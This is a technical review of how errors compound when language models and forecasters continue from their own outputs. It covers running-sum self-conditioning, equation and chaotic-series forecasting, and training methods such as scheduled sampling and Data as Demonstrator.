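Evidence on the second explanation is mixed. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) compares Qwen models that carried over their computation from one mathematics problem to the next with a baseline that did not. Carrying over computation lowered accuracy on later problems by half a percentage point when the first answer was correct, and by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, when it was wrong. This supports the view that deleting old reasoning limits the damage from mistakes.

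But deleting reasoning can also remove something the model needs. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B computed MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent steps. The model had to copy four large numbers exactly from step to step. With its earlier reasoning in the context, it produced the right code in 21 of 34 completed runs with one provider, though another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, gave no result. Without that reasoning, its success rate fell sharply. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping old reasoning likewise improved Qwen3's multi-turn tool use by about 2–5%. Neither experiment planted errors in the history, so they don't show how much deletion helps by removing mistakes.

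Deleting reasoning between turns also cannot help with a mistake made earlier in the same piece of reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) analyses failed attempts at visual puzzles, in which models usually misread the screen during the first steps. Doubts about the misreading appeared later in the reasoning in 89.4% of these attempts, but the model abandoned it in only 7.5%. These figures understate how often models recover, because attempts in which the model corrected itself would often have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) similarly describes a model returning to the same mistaken step several times, and suggests that confused earlier reasoning may itself encourage more confusion.

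### Shorter histories and self-checks

For models without reasoning, Sinha and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma 3 12B kept the running sum accurate for longer as this window shrank. A shorter window removes old mistakes but also shortens the input, so the improvement may come from either. The method works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A forecasting model limited to the last few hours of data, by contrast, would lose information about the daily cycle.

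A model's own earlier replies can also mislead it in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 150 conversations and found that this happened in about 14% of turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites experiments in which omitting the earlier replies recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Asking the model to check itself worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

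### Longer tasks and newer models

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are from 2025, and the developers have since released stronger models.

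Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code for simulated 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones in one set of tasks. The drop was much smaller when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, splitting a task's instructions over several messages lowers newer models' performance by 33%, compared with 39% for earlier models. These tests do not alter the models' histories, so the declines may come from length, difficulty or premature guesses as well as from self-conditioning.

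### Self-conditioning and exposure bias

Self-conditioning can result from accurate prediction, because texts that already contain mistakes tend to contain more of them. A model trained on such texts may correctly infer that another mistake is likely. In the strict sense, exposure bias means that the model continues its own output less well than the best possible predictor would.

In an invented example, 95% of the worked sums in the training data are careful, with errors in 1% of steps, and 5% are careless, with errors in 30%. A model that reproduces this distribution exactly has a 2.5% chance of getting the first step wrong. If it does, the sum is probably a careless one, so the chance of an error at the next step rises to 19%, and after two errors it rises to 29%. The model self-conditions strongly, but its excess error is zero on the measure that Arora and colleagues use, with the true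 distribution of the text as the oracle.

By the chain rule, rollouts from this predictor contain the same mixture of careful and careless sums as the training data. Mistakes cluster in some rollouts, but the average error rate is 2.5% at every step. So correct inference alone does not make accuracy fall with length in this example, but it can if the model also makes mistakes through lack of skill. Those mistakes make a careful sum look careless, so the model continues it as a careless one. As with the museum forecast of 83, the best continuation depends on where the history came from.

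Some evidence fits this interpretation. Self-conditioning persists in larger models, which are better at inferring what kind of text they are continuing. The mistakes also don't have to be the model's own. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers to spatial reasoning problems in the input to three leading models. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the answers appeared as the model's earlier replies and 39% when they appeared as the user's suggestion. Part of this drop came from copying. In seven smaller models, after a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question had been repeated ten times, at least 75% of the wrong choices matched it. Copying explains the running-sum errors less easily, because the correct total usually changes on every turn.

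Other evidence is harder to explain as sensible inference. Accuracy still fell substantially on most benchmarks when Cheng and colleagues told models that a draft was wrong, even though in ordinary text a correction often follows such a statement.

A model's own mistakes may do more damage in forecasting than in the running sum, for two reasons. First, a forecaster infers the pattern of the series from many past values, including its own predictions, while of its past totals, the model needs only the latest to update the sum. Second, a forecaster gets no new data during the rollout. In the running sum, the model receives a new, correct word on every turn, so a reasoning model can recalculate the total from reliable inputs.

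## Measured error growth in forecasts by language models

Physical equations with no random term are a good way to test long forecasts. The future they describe is fixed, so almost all of the error comes from the forecaster, and the rest comes from detail lost to rounding and a coarse grid. Bao and colleagues ran such a test on text-trained models without tuning them for the task.

### Ten steps of an equation

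Their main example is the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixed metal alloy separates into two phases. A quantity u varies along a line and changes over time according to

∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² + 2(u − u³).

The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring points. The second pushes u towards −1 or +1, which stand for the two phases.

Bao and colleagues started from random curves and recorded the solution at 14 points along the line and 26 moments in time. The 14 values at one moment form a time slice. Three Llama-3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, received the first 16 slices as three-digit integers, with no instructions or equation, and generated the next ten. Each slice takes 27 tokens (14 values and 13 commas), and a ten-slice forecast is a rollout of 140 numbers. The researchers kept the output in the correct format by blocking every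 token except three-digit numbers and commas and inserting the semicolons between slices themselves.

The root-mean-square error over the 14 points of each slice, averaged over 20 random starts, grew as a power of the number of steps, so it follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. No model's forecast diverged. In the plotted example, the largest model's forecast stayed close to the true solution, while the smallest model's lost much of its structure. The error curve had the same form for two models from other families, Phi-4 and SmolLM3, and for equations describing heat, waves and a spreading population. In a longer Allen–Cahn test, with 31 slices of history and 15 to predict, the Llama models had much lower errors at the longer horizons than two simple baselines. One repeated the last slice, and the other applied a linear rule fitted to the history.

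Bao and colleagues liken this growth to the way errors accumulate in classical finite-difference solvers. Such a solver computes each slice from the one before, using a formula derived from the equation. It applies the same formula whether the previous slice is the true solution or its own earlier output, so it cannot have exposure bias, yet its errors still accumulate. Small new errors adding up at each step are therefore enough to explain power-law growth. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) applies the error recursion to other kinds of neural solver and likewise finds at most linear growth unless a prediction step enlarges differences in its input.

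### How much ten steps can show

Ten steps are too few to tell slow geometric growth from a power law. The table shows the results of the error recursion when every step adds a new error of one unit in the same direction. For each value of A, it gives the power of n that matches the error at steps 1 and 10, and the error that this power law predicts at step 96.

| A | Error at step 10 | Matching power | Power law extended to step 96 | Actual error at step 96 |
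|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | n^0.81 | 41 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | n | 96 | 96 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | n^1.10 | 151 | 2,144 |

Over the first ten steps, no curve differs from its power law by more than about 10%, a gap that would be easy to miss in an average over 20 starts. By step 96, the power law is four times too high in the first case and 14 times too low in the last. Strong expansion would show up sooner. With A = 1.5, the error is already 113 units at step 10, and the curve clearly bends upwards on logarithmic axes. The experiment therefore rules out strong expansion for these models but doesn't rule out slow expansion.

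The equation itself was also unlikely to amplify errors much. Its second term makes a small error in u change at a rate of 2 − 6u², and smoothing can only reduce the largest error. The slices are 0.02 time units apart, so the true dynamics multiply an error by at most e^0.04, or about 1.04, from one slice to the next. Where u is near −1 or +1, they shrink it to about 0.92 of its size. Over the whole forecast, the equation can enlarge an error by at most half. *Machine Learning-Enabled Time-Skipping Method* (2026), which uses a version of the same equation to test a numerical method, notes that the equation tends towards a contracting regime and adds an outside force to get beyond it. None of the four equations is chaotic, but the wave equation is a somewhat harder case because it conserves energy, so disturbances persist.

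Although these equations fully determine the future, the experiment does not separate exposure bias from errors carried forward. A solver could help separate them by continuing from the model's own ninth slice to compute the best possible tenth. The published curves show only the distance from the true solution. In a forecaster that is not a language model, self-generated inputs raised the error by up to 28.8%, but a corresponding figure cannot be determined from the Allen–Cahn curves.

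### Errors within a time slice

The model writes each slice as a short rollout, from left to right, with the values it has already written in its context. Bao and colleagues gave the models 50 true slices, asked them to predict the next one, and varied the number of grid points per slice from 2 to 40. The error grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, even though it was averaged over them. A stable classical solver normally gets no worse on a finer grid. The smallest Llama model's error grew fastest, and on fine grids its predictions were worse than a copy of the previous slice.

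This might be error compounding along the slice, but with 40 points the input is also about 20 times as long as with two, and the model has to infer how 40 values influence one another. If errors built up from left to right, they should be largest at the right-hand end. In the ten-step example with 14 points, the two larger models' errors were spread fairly evenly along the line, which is evidence against a strong build-up at that length. The smallest model's errors were concentrated at particular points, even after averaging over 20 runs from the same start. Averaging would have removed most of the random variation from sampling, so these errors suggest a bias in the model.

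### Growing confidence

Bao and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As the error grew during the rollouts, entropy fell, so the models became more confident in each new value. The researchers suggest that the models reinforce their own beliefs.

The fall in entropy has less troubling explanations. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next value given the values already written, not uncertainty about those earlier values. Even a perfect solver, with no uncertainty about the next slice, would carry an old error forward. Entropy also fell in the one-step tests as the true history grew beyond about ten slices. Allen–Cahn solutions also settle towards −1 and +1, where the next value should be easier to predict. Whatever the cause, low entropy late in a rollout does not show that the forecast is accurate. The spread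 of several complete continuations is a better guide because it includes the effect of earlier choices.

### More history or a longer rollout

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, LLaMA-13b's predictions improved as it observed more of a series. The loss, which compared the model's probabilities with the correct ones at every position, fell roughly as a power of the number of values observed. It also fell quickly for random chains that jump between four states, even though the model could learn the randomly drawn jump probabilities only from the series. The loss for Brownian motion, which wanders without settling into a stable distribution, departed clearly from the power law.

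These loss curves all use true histories, so they too measure fresh error, not how error grows in a rollout. The context also gets longer in a rollout, but with the model's own predictions instead of the new observations of the system that Liu and colleagues added.

In the one-step tests of Bao and colleagues, accuracy likewise improved as the number of true slices rose from 2 to 40. With ten or more, the largest Llama model matched the classical solvers and sometimes did better. Part of that improvement probably came from shorter time steps. The total simulated time stayed the same, so adding slices shortened each step, and the slice to be predicted differed less from the last one in the history.

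### Chaotic series

The largest tests on chaotic series use models trained on time series, not language models that write digits. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* gave Chronos, which has the architecture of the language model T5, 512 values from each series and had it forecast the next 300. The series came from 135 systems with 20 starting points each. The 300 steps equal ten Lyapunov times, during which a tiny error grows about 22,000-fold, so a forecast can't realistically follow the exact path to the end. The main measure of accuracy was the number of steps before the percentage error passed a fixed threshold.

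In one forecast of the Lorenz system, Chronos stayed close to the true path for more than three Lyapunov times, but a different starting point could make the forecast much worse. Even so, across all the systems, the three largest versions of Chronos stayed within the error threshold for longer than most networks trained separately on each system. Only one of those networks, NBEATS, performed comparably.

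Chronos often forecast by finding an earlier stretch of the series that resembled the latest values and copying what came next. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turned this into a forecasting method that needs no training. The method finds the earlier run of D values most similar to the last D values and copies everything that followed it. When it reaches the end of the history, it returns to where it started copying and repeats.

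Suppose the history is 20, 50, 80, 60, 30, 21, 52 and D is 2. The last two values, 21 and 52, are closest to the opening pair, 20 and 50, so the forecast is 80, 60, 30, 21, 52, and then the same five values over and over.

The method's forecasts of a chaotic system fail even though it does not pass its own predictions through a learned rule, whose slope could amplify errors and which could make new ones when given an unfamiliar history. They fail because the earlier stretch began from a slightly different state, and the system's own dynamics made the two paths diverge.

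A longer history contains better matches. Zhang and Gilpin show that the initial mismatch shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits. When d is 2, doubling the history therefore adds only ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, Lyapunov times to the prediction time given by the earlier formula. That is about ten more steps in a 300-step forecast.

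A copied forecast remains plausible after it diverges from the system's true path. Its values all come from an earlier episode, so its peaks have realistic heights and its rises and falls come in a realistic order. Zhang and Gilpin ran forecasts for 10,000 steps from a history of 2,000 values. In the systems they plot, the copies matched the true mix of frequencies better than the forecasts of the two best trained models did, even though a copy only repeats itself.

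### Plausible paths and flat averages

With 512 values of history, parroting forecast the 135 systems more accurately than Chronos and five other pretrained forecasters. Chronos did better when the history was short, partly because it can continue a local trend. Several of the other models failed because their forecasts soon flattened out near the series average. Zhang and Gilpin connect this flattening with training on squared error, which TimesFM and Time-MoE use. Chronos trains on cross-entropy, which encourages varied paths.

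Flattening is sensible when forecasts are scored by squared error. If a series has a standard deviation of 1, a constant forecast at its average has a typical error of 1. A realistic path that is no longer correlated with the true one has a typical error of √2, or 1.41, because both paths vary. Either forecast's error eventually levels off, but only because the series stays within a limited range, so a flat end to an error curve is not evidence that a model has recovered from its mistakes.

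The choice of metric can affect which kind of failure looks worse. The main measure in both chaos studies divides each error by the combined size of the forecast and the true value. Zhang and Gilpin centred every series on zero, so a forecast of exactly zero, the average, gets the worst possible score at every step. Parroting also had the lowest absolute and squared error on the chaotic systems, so its lead there was not due to that measure. On recorded heartbeats, the ranking depended on the metric. At a horizon of 50 steps, parroting had the lowest absolute error (0.62, against 0.68 for the forecaster Moirai), but Moirai had the lowest squared error (0.85, against 0.92 for parroting).

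LLMTime samples several continuations of a series and uses their median at each step as its forecast. Each continuation may look like the series, but once they have drifted apart, their peaks no longer coincide and the median moves towards the middle of the series' range. A plot of the median can then look as though the model lost the pattern, even though every continuation kept it.

### Copying from a self-generated history

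A language model trained on text may also forecast by copying. Transformers develop induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could produce parroting, and that this might explain both why text-trained models can forecast at all and why the loss in the experiments of Liu and colleagues falls as the history gets longer. They did not test models that write numbers as digits, and their argument does not yet cover strongly random series such as the four-state chains.

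If a model forecasts by copying an earlier stretch of the series, a rollout gives it no evidence that the copy has gone wrong. With true values as input, the match would gradually get worse and the model could switch to a better one. In a rollout, the copied values match their source exactly, so the match improves at every step, which should raise the probability the model assigns to continuing the copy. Entropy would then fall while error grew, as happened in the Allen–Cahn rollouts, though no experiment has tied that result to copying. The effect is also not clearly exposure bias, because even the best possible forecaster would receive no new data during a rollout.

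### Ordinary series and a statistical baseline

Cao and Wang (2024), in *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting*, compared LLMTime, running on GPT-3.5, with ARIMA. ARIMA is a statistical method that predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, usually after replacing the series with the changes from step to step. The data included eight classic series, such as monthly air passengers, milk production and sunspots, as well as the exports of six countries. LLMTime did markedly worse than ARIMA on the classic series, especially when values kept rising. Its forecast of air passengers dropped sharply, while ARIMA's stayed close to the data.

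Cao and Wang also made an artificial signal, cos(2πt) + cos(2t) plus random noise, and had both methods predict 100 points from the previous 400. LLMTime's mean squared error was much higher than the other method's at all four noise levels. They conclude that LLMTime works well only when a series repeats itself completely.

Cao and Wang's result for GPT-3.5 would fit a model that copies earlier stretches of the series. One of the two waves repeats every 1 unit of time and the other every π units, so their sum never repeats exactly. It comes very close after 22 units, because 22 is almost exactly 7π. But the 400 points cover only about 20 units, so any stretch available to copy is a poorer match. For example, shifting the series by 3 units gives errors as large as 0.28, even without the noise. ARIMA can represent both waves with a few weights, without a matching earlier stretch. Cao and Wang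 did not examine how GPT-3.5 produced its forecasts, so copying is only a possible explanation.

Feedback alone cannot explain the gap between ARIMA and GPT-3.5, because ARIMA also forecasts by rollout. But ARIMA's weights were fitted to each series, while GPT-3.5 had to infer the pattern from the prompt. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also have made GPT-3.5 less accurate. Bao and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy in the two smaller Llama models, but not in the largest.

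The comparison uses a single error score for each forecast, covering all its steps. This score cannot show whether LLMTime started badly or got worse as it went on, and for real series it also includes error due to the uncertainty of the future. Ashok and colleagues obtained much better results with models from 2026, but their scores have the same limits. They show that current models can write long, useful forecasts, but not how the error grows from step to step.

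### Newer models solving equations

*When LLMs Solve ODEs* (Rushdi, 2026) comes closer to measuring the separate steps. The study had six frontier models write out numerical solutions of differential equations. Unlike in forecasting, the models were given the rule and did not have to infer it from data. Some models gave nearly the same answer each time, but for others the error varied more than 1,000-fold between runs of the same prompt. The equations are deterministic, so this variation comes from the models. The average error over a few runs could therefore depend almost entirely on the worst run.

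Rushdi describes three ways a solution can fail. It may diverge catastrophically. It may satisfy a conservation law trivially, as a pendulum forecast would if every line of the output repeated the first position and speed. Or it may drift out of phase, with the right motion at the wrong time. Phase drift can make the error rise and then fall. If a pendulum has a period of 20 steps and the forecast has a period of 21, the two are in opposition after 210 steps, when the error can reach twice the amplitude. After 420 steps they are back in phase and the error is close to zero.

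A check on conserved quantities such as energy detects the first kind of failure but misses phase drift. When Rushdi told models to preserve these quantities, some produced solutions that did so but were still wrong. Bao and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B kept the total heat in an insulated rod closer to its true value than coarse classical solvers did. That result calls for similar caution, because the total can be right even when the heat is in the wrong places.

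The second check, step consistency, tests whether each step of the output obeys the equation, starting from the state the model itself wrote, so it doesn't require the true solution. Within each model, ranking solutions by this check closely matched ranking them by their actual error, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

Step consistency in effect measures the new error a model makes when it continues from its own earlier predictions, which the error curves in the other studies cannot measure. The correlations show that runs with worse steps end up further from the truth, but not whether earlier mistakes make later steps worse. Testing that would require giving the same model true states from the same stage of the solution and comparing its step consistency on those with its step consistency on its own predictions.

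## Training methods that reduce the mismatch

A model trained with teacher forcing first continues from its own output when someone uses it. Researchers have tried to change this by mixing the model's predictions into its training histories, by scoring whole rollouts instead of single steps, and by having a stronger model assess its output. They tested most of these methods on recurrent networks, simple models of physical systems and purpose-built forecasters, but tested reinforcement learning and number-aware losses on language models that output numbers.

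### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling changes the history that the model reads during training but not the token it has to predict. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, go through each training sequence in order and do the following at every position:

1. The model predicts the next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one.
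2. A weighted coin decides which token joins the history. With probability ε it is the true token, and otherwise it is one sampled from the model's own prediction.
3. The model predicts the following token from this mixed history.

Setting ε = 1 gives teacher forcing. Training starts at or near this value because an untrained model's samples are almost random. It then lowers ε linearly, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve.

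The method improved image captions, raising their BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. It also improved a model that writes out the grammatical structure of sentences. Training without the true tokens from the start gave very poor results on both tasks, with a caption score of 11.2.

The method's effect is clearer in a speech experiment, where the model assigned one of 180 labels to each short frame of a recording, using the sound and the preceding labels.

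| Chance of a true previous label in training | Frames wrong after true labels | Frames wrong after the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Falling from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Falling from 0.5 to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Falling from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 0 throughout | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two error columns come from different sets of recordings, so the gap between them is approximate. It shrinks from 31 percentage points to almost nothing, but mainly because the error after true labels more than doubles. Bengio and colleagues explain that the same label often lasts for several frames, so a teacher-forced model relies on the previous label and makes little use of the sound. A model trained on its own unreliable labels learns to ignore them and use the sound instead. A forecasting model has no equivalent of the sound. If it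 learns to give little weight to its recent predictions, it can rely only on the true history, which gets further away with every step.

The original scheduled sampling algorithm also slows transformer training. With teacher forcing, a transformer can process every position of a training sequence at once, because all the inputs are known in advance. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that the original algorithm has to process positions in order, since each sampled token depends on the ones before it. For a forecast of 384 tokens, that means up to 384 passes instead of one. The evidence that scheduled sampling helps transformers is mixed. *Flipped Classroom* (Teutsch and Mäder, 2022) reports that an earlier test on two translation tasks found an improvement in only one.

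### The wrong optimum

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) used sequences of two items to show that scheduled sampling can favour the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

If training keeps the true x₁, the best prediction of x₂ is the correct one, P(x₂ | x₁). If training replaces x₁ with a sample z from the model, the target x₂ still comes from the recorded sequence. The model drew z without regard to that sequence, so z carries no information about x₂. The best prediction is then P(x₂), the overall frequency of each second item whatever came first. The full objective combines the two cases:

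KL(P(x₁)‖Q(x₁)) + ε E[KL(P(x₂|z)‖Q(x₂|z))] + (1 − ε) E[KL(P(x₂)‖Q(x₂|z))].

The value z comes from the data in the middle term and from the model in the last term. As ε falls to zero, the optimum becomes P(x₁)P(x₂), which treats the items as unrelated. For values of ε between 0 and 1, the optimum lies between this product and the true distribution.

Suppose that half of all weekends at a museum are quiet on both days and half are busy on both. With ε = 0.5, the history contains the true Saturday half the time, and Sunday always matches it. The rest of the time it contains a sampled Saturday, which matches the recorded Sunday only half the time, by chance. The model therefore learns that a quiet Saturday is followed by a quiet Sunday 75% of the time, and a quarter of the weekends it generates have one quiet day and one busy day, which never happens at the museum and which a model trained with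 teacher forcing would learn never to generate.

Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which symbols are common at each position and ignoring the preceding ones. The speech model that ignored its own labels fits this description. He suspected that the method did well on captions partly because training stopped before the model reached the optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection but notes that scheduled sampling did produce more robust output in experiments, so something about teacher forcing needed fixing.

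The objection is much weaker when the series is deterministic. If the true history fixes both x₁ and x₂, a model that generates a slightly wrong x₁ should still predict the recorded x₂. The physical equations that Bao and colleagues used are close to this case, unlike daily visitor counts.

### Data as Demonstrator

DAgger has an expert label the situations that the learner itself reached, then retrains the learner on the old and new examples together. A recorded series has no expert to ask. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, used the recording itself instead, in a method called Data as Demonstrator. A thesis by Venkatraman (2017) gives the steps:

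1. Train a one-step model on pairs of consecutive true values.
2. Roll the model out from the start of each recorded sequence.
3. Pair each predicted value with the true value for the next time step, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Retrain on all the data and repeat. Keep the version with the lowest rollout error on separate validation sequences.

In the museum example, training would pair the mistaken forecast of 83 with the recorded 85. The model would learn to treat the 83 as a blip and return to the true values.

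The method inherits a guarantee from DAgger. As the number of rounds grows, at least one version of the model has an average error on its own rollouts no higher than the error of the best single model on all the collected pairs, plus a term that shrinks to zero. For certain simple models, total error then grows only in proportion to the horizon T, compared with the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning. But the guarantee assumes fresh sequences in every round, while in practice the rounds share one set. The error bound is also high if the added pairs contradict one another, because no single model fits them well.

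Venkatraman's experiments used kernel-based regression and random forests, not language models. With kernel-based regression, the method reduced rollout error by 45% on a simulated pendulum, 57% on a pole balanced on a cart and 43% on a helicopter. With random forests, it reduced the helicopter's rollout error by only 0.3%. Error on the enlarged training set initially rose, because continuing from bad predictions is harder than continuing from true values.

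In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to real data from a toy car on a track. The ordinary fit had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, so it multiplied some disturbances by that factor at every step, or 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, so the same disturbances would shrink to about two-thirds of their size over 300 steps. The 300-step error fell from 0.541 to 0.029. On a second run of the car, where the ordinary fit already forecast well, the 300-step error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the ordinary fit was better at some other horizons.

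### When the recorded value is a poor label

Scheduled sampling and Data as Demonstrator both use the recorded next value as the correct target, even when the model generated the values before it. This is reasonable after one small error, but *Professor Forcing* points out that the target may be wrong after several self-generated steps in a row.

Timing errors cause one kind of conflict between training targets. Suppose hourly demand is 80, 90, 100, 90, 80, and the model's rollout runs an hour late, giving 70, 80, 90, 100, 90. At the third hour, the rollout has just risen from 80 to 90, and the next recorded value is 90. In the real series, a rise from 80 to 90 is followed by 100. A model that reads only the last two values is therefore trained to predict both 90 and 100 from the same input. If both examples are equally common, training with squared error teaches it to predict 95, which is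 wrong in both cases.

Randomness causes a deeper problem that affects even a perfect model. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair coin that someone flips once and then leaves alone. In half of all rollouts, a perfect model's coin lands differently from the recorded one. If the model's coin shows tails and the recorded coin shows heads, the model correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the training target is heads. Retraining on the model's states paired with the recorded targets would teach it that a coin lying on a table turns over half the time.

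The harm comes from feeding back samples. In the series that grows by 50 a week plus a random shock, a model that feeds back its average prediction goes from 600 to 650 to 700. The recorded values for the following week average 750, so the model correctly learns to add 50. A model that feeds back samples might reach 760 in week two, but the recorded values for week three would still average 750. It would learn to drop back to the trend after a high value, whereas a real series that reached 760 would average 810 the next week. LLMTime forecasts by sampling, so training a language model this way on a noisy series would carry this risk.

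Venkatraman suggests leaving out predictions that have strayed too far from the true path. *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction* (2018) adds the rollout step number to the model's input, so the model can give different answers for the same value at different steps. For example, it could continue an observed 83 with 88 and a predicted 83 with 85. This addresses the ambiguity that Green and colleagues describe. It doesn't help with the coin, since the recorded outcome after a sampled tails is equally likely to be heads or tails at any step.

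The assumption is sounder for deterministic systems. Talvitie proves that when the system is deterministic and the actions do not depend on its state, a model's error on its own predicted states bounds the error in its long-range value estimates more tightly than its error on true states does.

### Reversing the schedule

Chaotic systems are deterministic, but small errors in them grow quickly, so they should suit these methods well. Teutsch and Mäder trained small recurrent networks on six such systems. Each network read 150 true values and then forecast one Lyapunov time, or 12 to 182 steps depending on the system. They compared teacher forcing, training only on the model's own predictions, and schedules that moved gradually from one to the other in either direction.

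The table gives the error as a percentage of the series' standard deviation. In the two schedules shown, each step used either the true or the predicted value, chosen at random.

| System | True values only | Own predictions only | Falling share of true values | Rising share of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 34.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| Rössler | 0.74 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.019 |
| Hyper-Rössler | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
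| Lorenz | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Lorenz 96 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Scheduled sampling, which lowers the share of teacher forcing during training, beat both constant methods on Rössler and Lorenz but lost to one of them on the other three systems. The reverse schedule, which starts with the model's own predictions and ends with teacher forcing, beat all the other methods on every system. On the sixth system, Mackey-Glass, its error was 0.10%, compared with 0.39% for training only on the model's own predictions. Across the six systems, the better of two schedules that raise the share of teacher forcing reduced the error by 25% to 81% compared with the better constant method.

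The mismatch alone doesn't easily explain these results. On Rössler, the rising schedule reached pure teacher forcing after 500 passes through the data, so the network saw only true histories for the remaining 4,000 or so passes. Yet its rollouts had about one-fortieth of the error of a network trained only on true histories. The early phase seems to have led training to a better solution, which teacher forcing then refined. Longer training contributed, but the rising schedule also did better when Teutsch and Mäder compared the networks after the same number of passes.

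Teutsch and Mäder tried ten schedule lengths, from 62 to 32,000 passes, and report the best for each system, while the constant methods had no such setting to tune. This could inflate the schedules' gains over the constant methods, but not the difference between the two directions, which were tuned the same way. On measurements from a real laser, the rising schedule beat training on the model's own predictions by 6% at 20 steps and 26% at 200. The study did not test language models. The reverse schedule would begin by feeding the model its own output when that output is worst, though a pretrained language model might be a better starting point because it already writes plausible numbers.

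Adding random noise to the true histories can prepare a model for imperfect ones with less compute than training on its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues tried a crude form of this on captions, replacing true words with words picked at random. It raised the score from 28.8 to 29.2, less than a quarter of the gain from using the model's own words. For numbers, noise mainly makes the model less sensitive to its input. If the best prediction is to repeat the last value, and training adds noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the series', the fitted slope A falls from 1 to 0.99. Over 96 steps, an old error then shrinks to 38% of its size, but so does any real departure from the average. Random noise also differs from the many rollout errors that have a consistent direction, such as those of the model that always adds 40.

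Some designs directly limit the model's sensitivity to earlier errors. *SMORE* (Li, Li and Pan, 2026) trains a neural simulator of physical equations with scheduled sampling and a penalty on dynamics that amplify disturbances. F-LLM, a forecaster built on a language model, uses a smoothness penalty.

### Losses over whole rollouts

In scheduled sampling as Bengio and colleagues implemented it, training does not backpropagate through the choice of a sampled token. The model learns to continue from that token, but not to avoid choosing tokens that lead to later errors. If the outputs are continuous numbers, training can instead run the whole forecast, sum the errors and backpropagate through every step.

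Training on multi-step forecasts is difficult because the influence of later steps depends heavily on the model's parameters. In a linear model, the forecast after t steps is Aᵗ times the starting value, so its sensitivity to a small change in A is proportional to t × A^(t−1). At step 96, this factor is about 9,900 if A is 1.05, so the last steps dominate training. If A is 0.9, the factor is about 0.004, and the last steps have almost no influence.

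Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *AROpt*, give later steps less weight. They work with transformer forecasters, not language models, that predict a block of values at once and then take that block as input for the next. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the mean squared errors of successive blocks in a rollout. The loss is

e₁ + Σ γᵏ [(1 − β) eₖ₊₁ + β |eₖ₊₁ − eₖ|],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1, γ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Training treats the eₖ inside the absolute value as a constant, so it cannot reduce the loss by making the earlier block worse.

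The factor γ halves the weight of each successive block. The absolute value is based on the belief that error should grow along a rollout. A block with a larger error than the one before gets its full weight, while a block with a smaller error gets 1 − 2β, or 80%, of its weight. Reducing the later error still always reduces the loss. Since the adjustment is at most a fifth, most of any benefit probably comes simply from training on rollouts.

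A model trained with AROpt on 96-value blocks was rolled out eight times. The next table compares its mean squared error with that of ordinary models built to predict 720 values at once. Each cell gives the rollout's error first, then the ordinary model's.

| Forecaster | Electricity | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.238 / 0.225 | 0.496 / 0.467 | 0.338 / 0.358 |
| iInformer | 0.229 / 0.255 | 0.502 / 0.713 | 0.322 / 0.377 |
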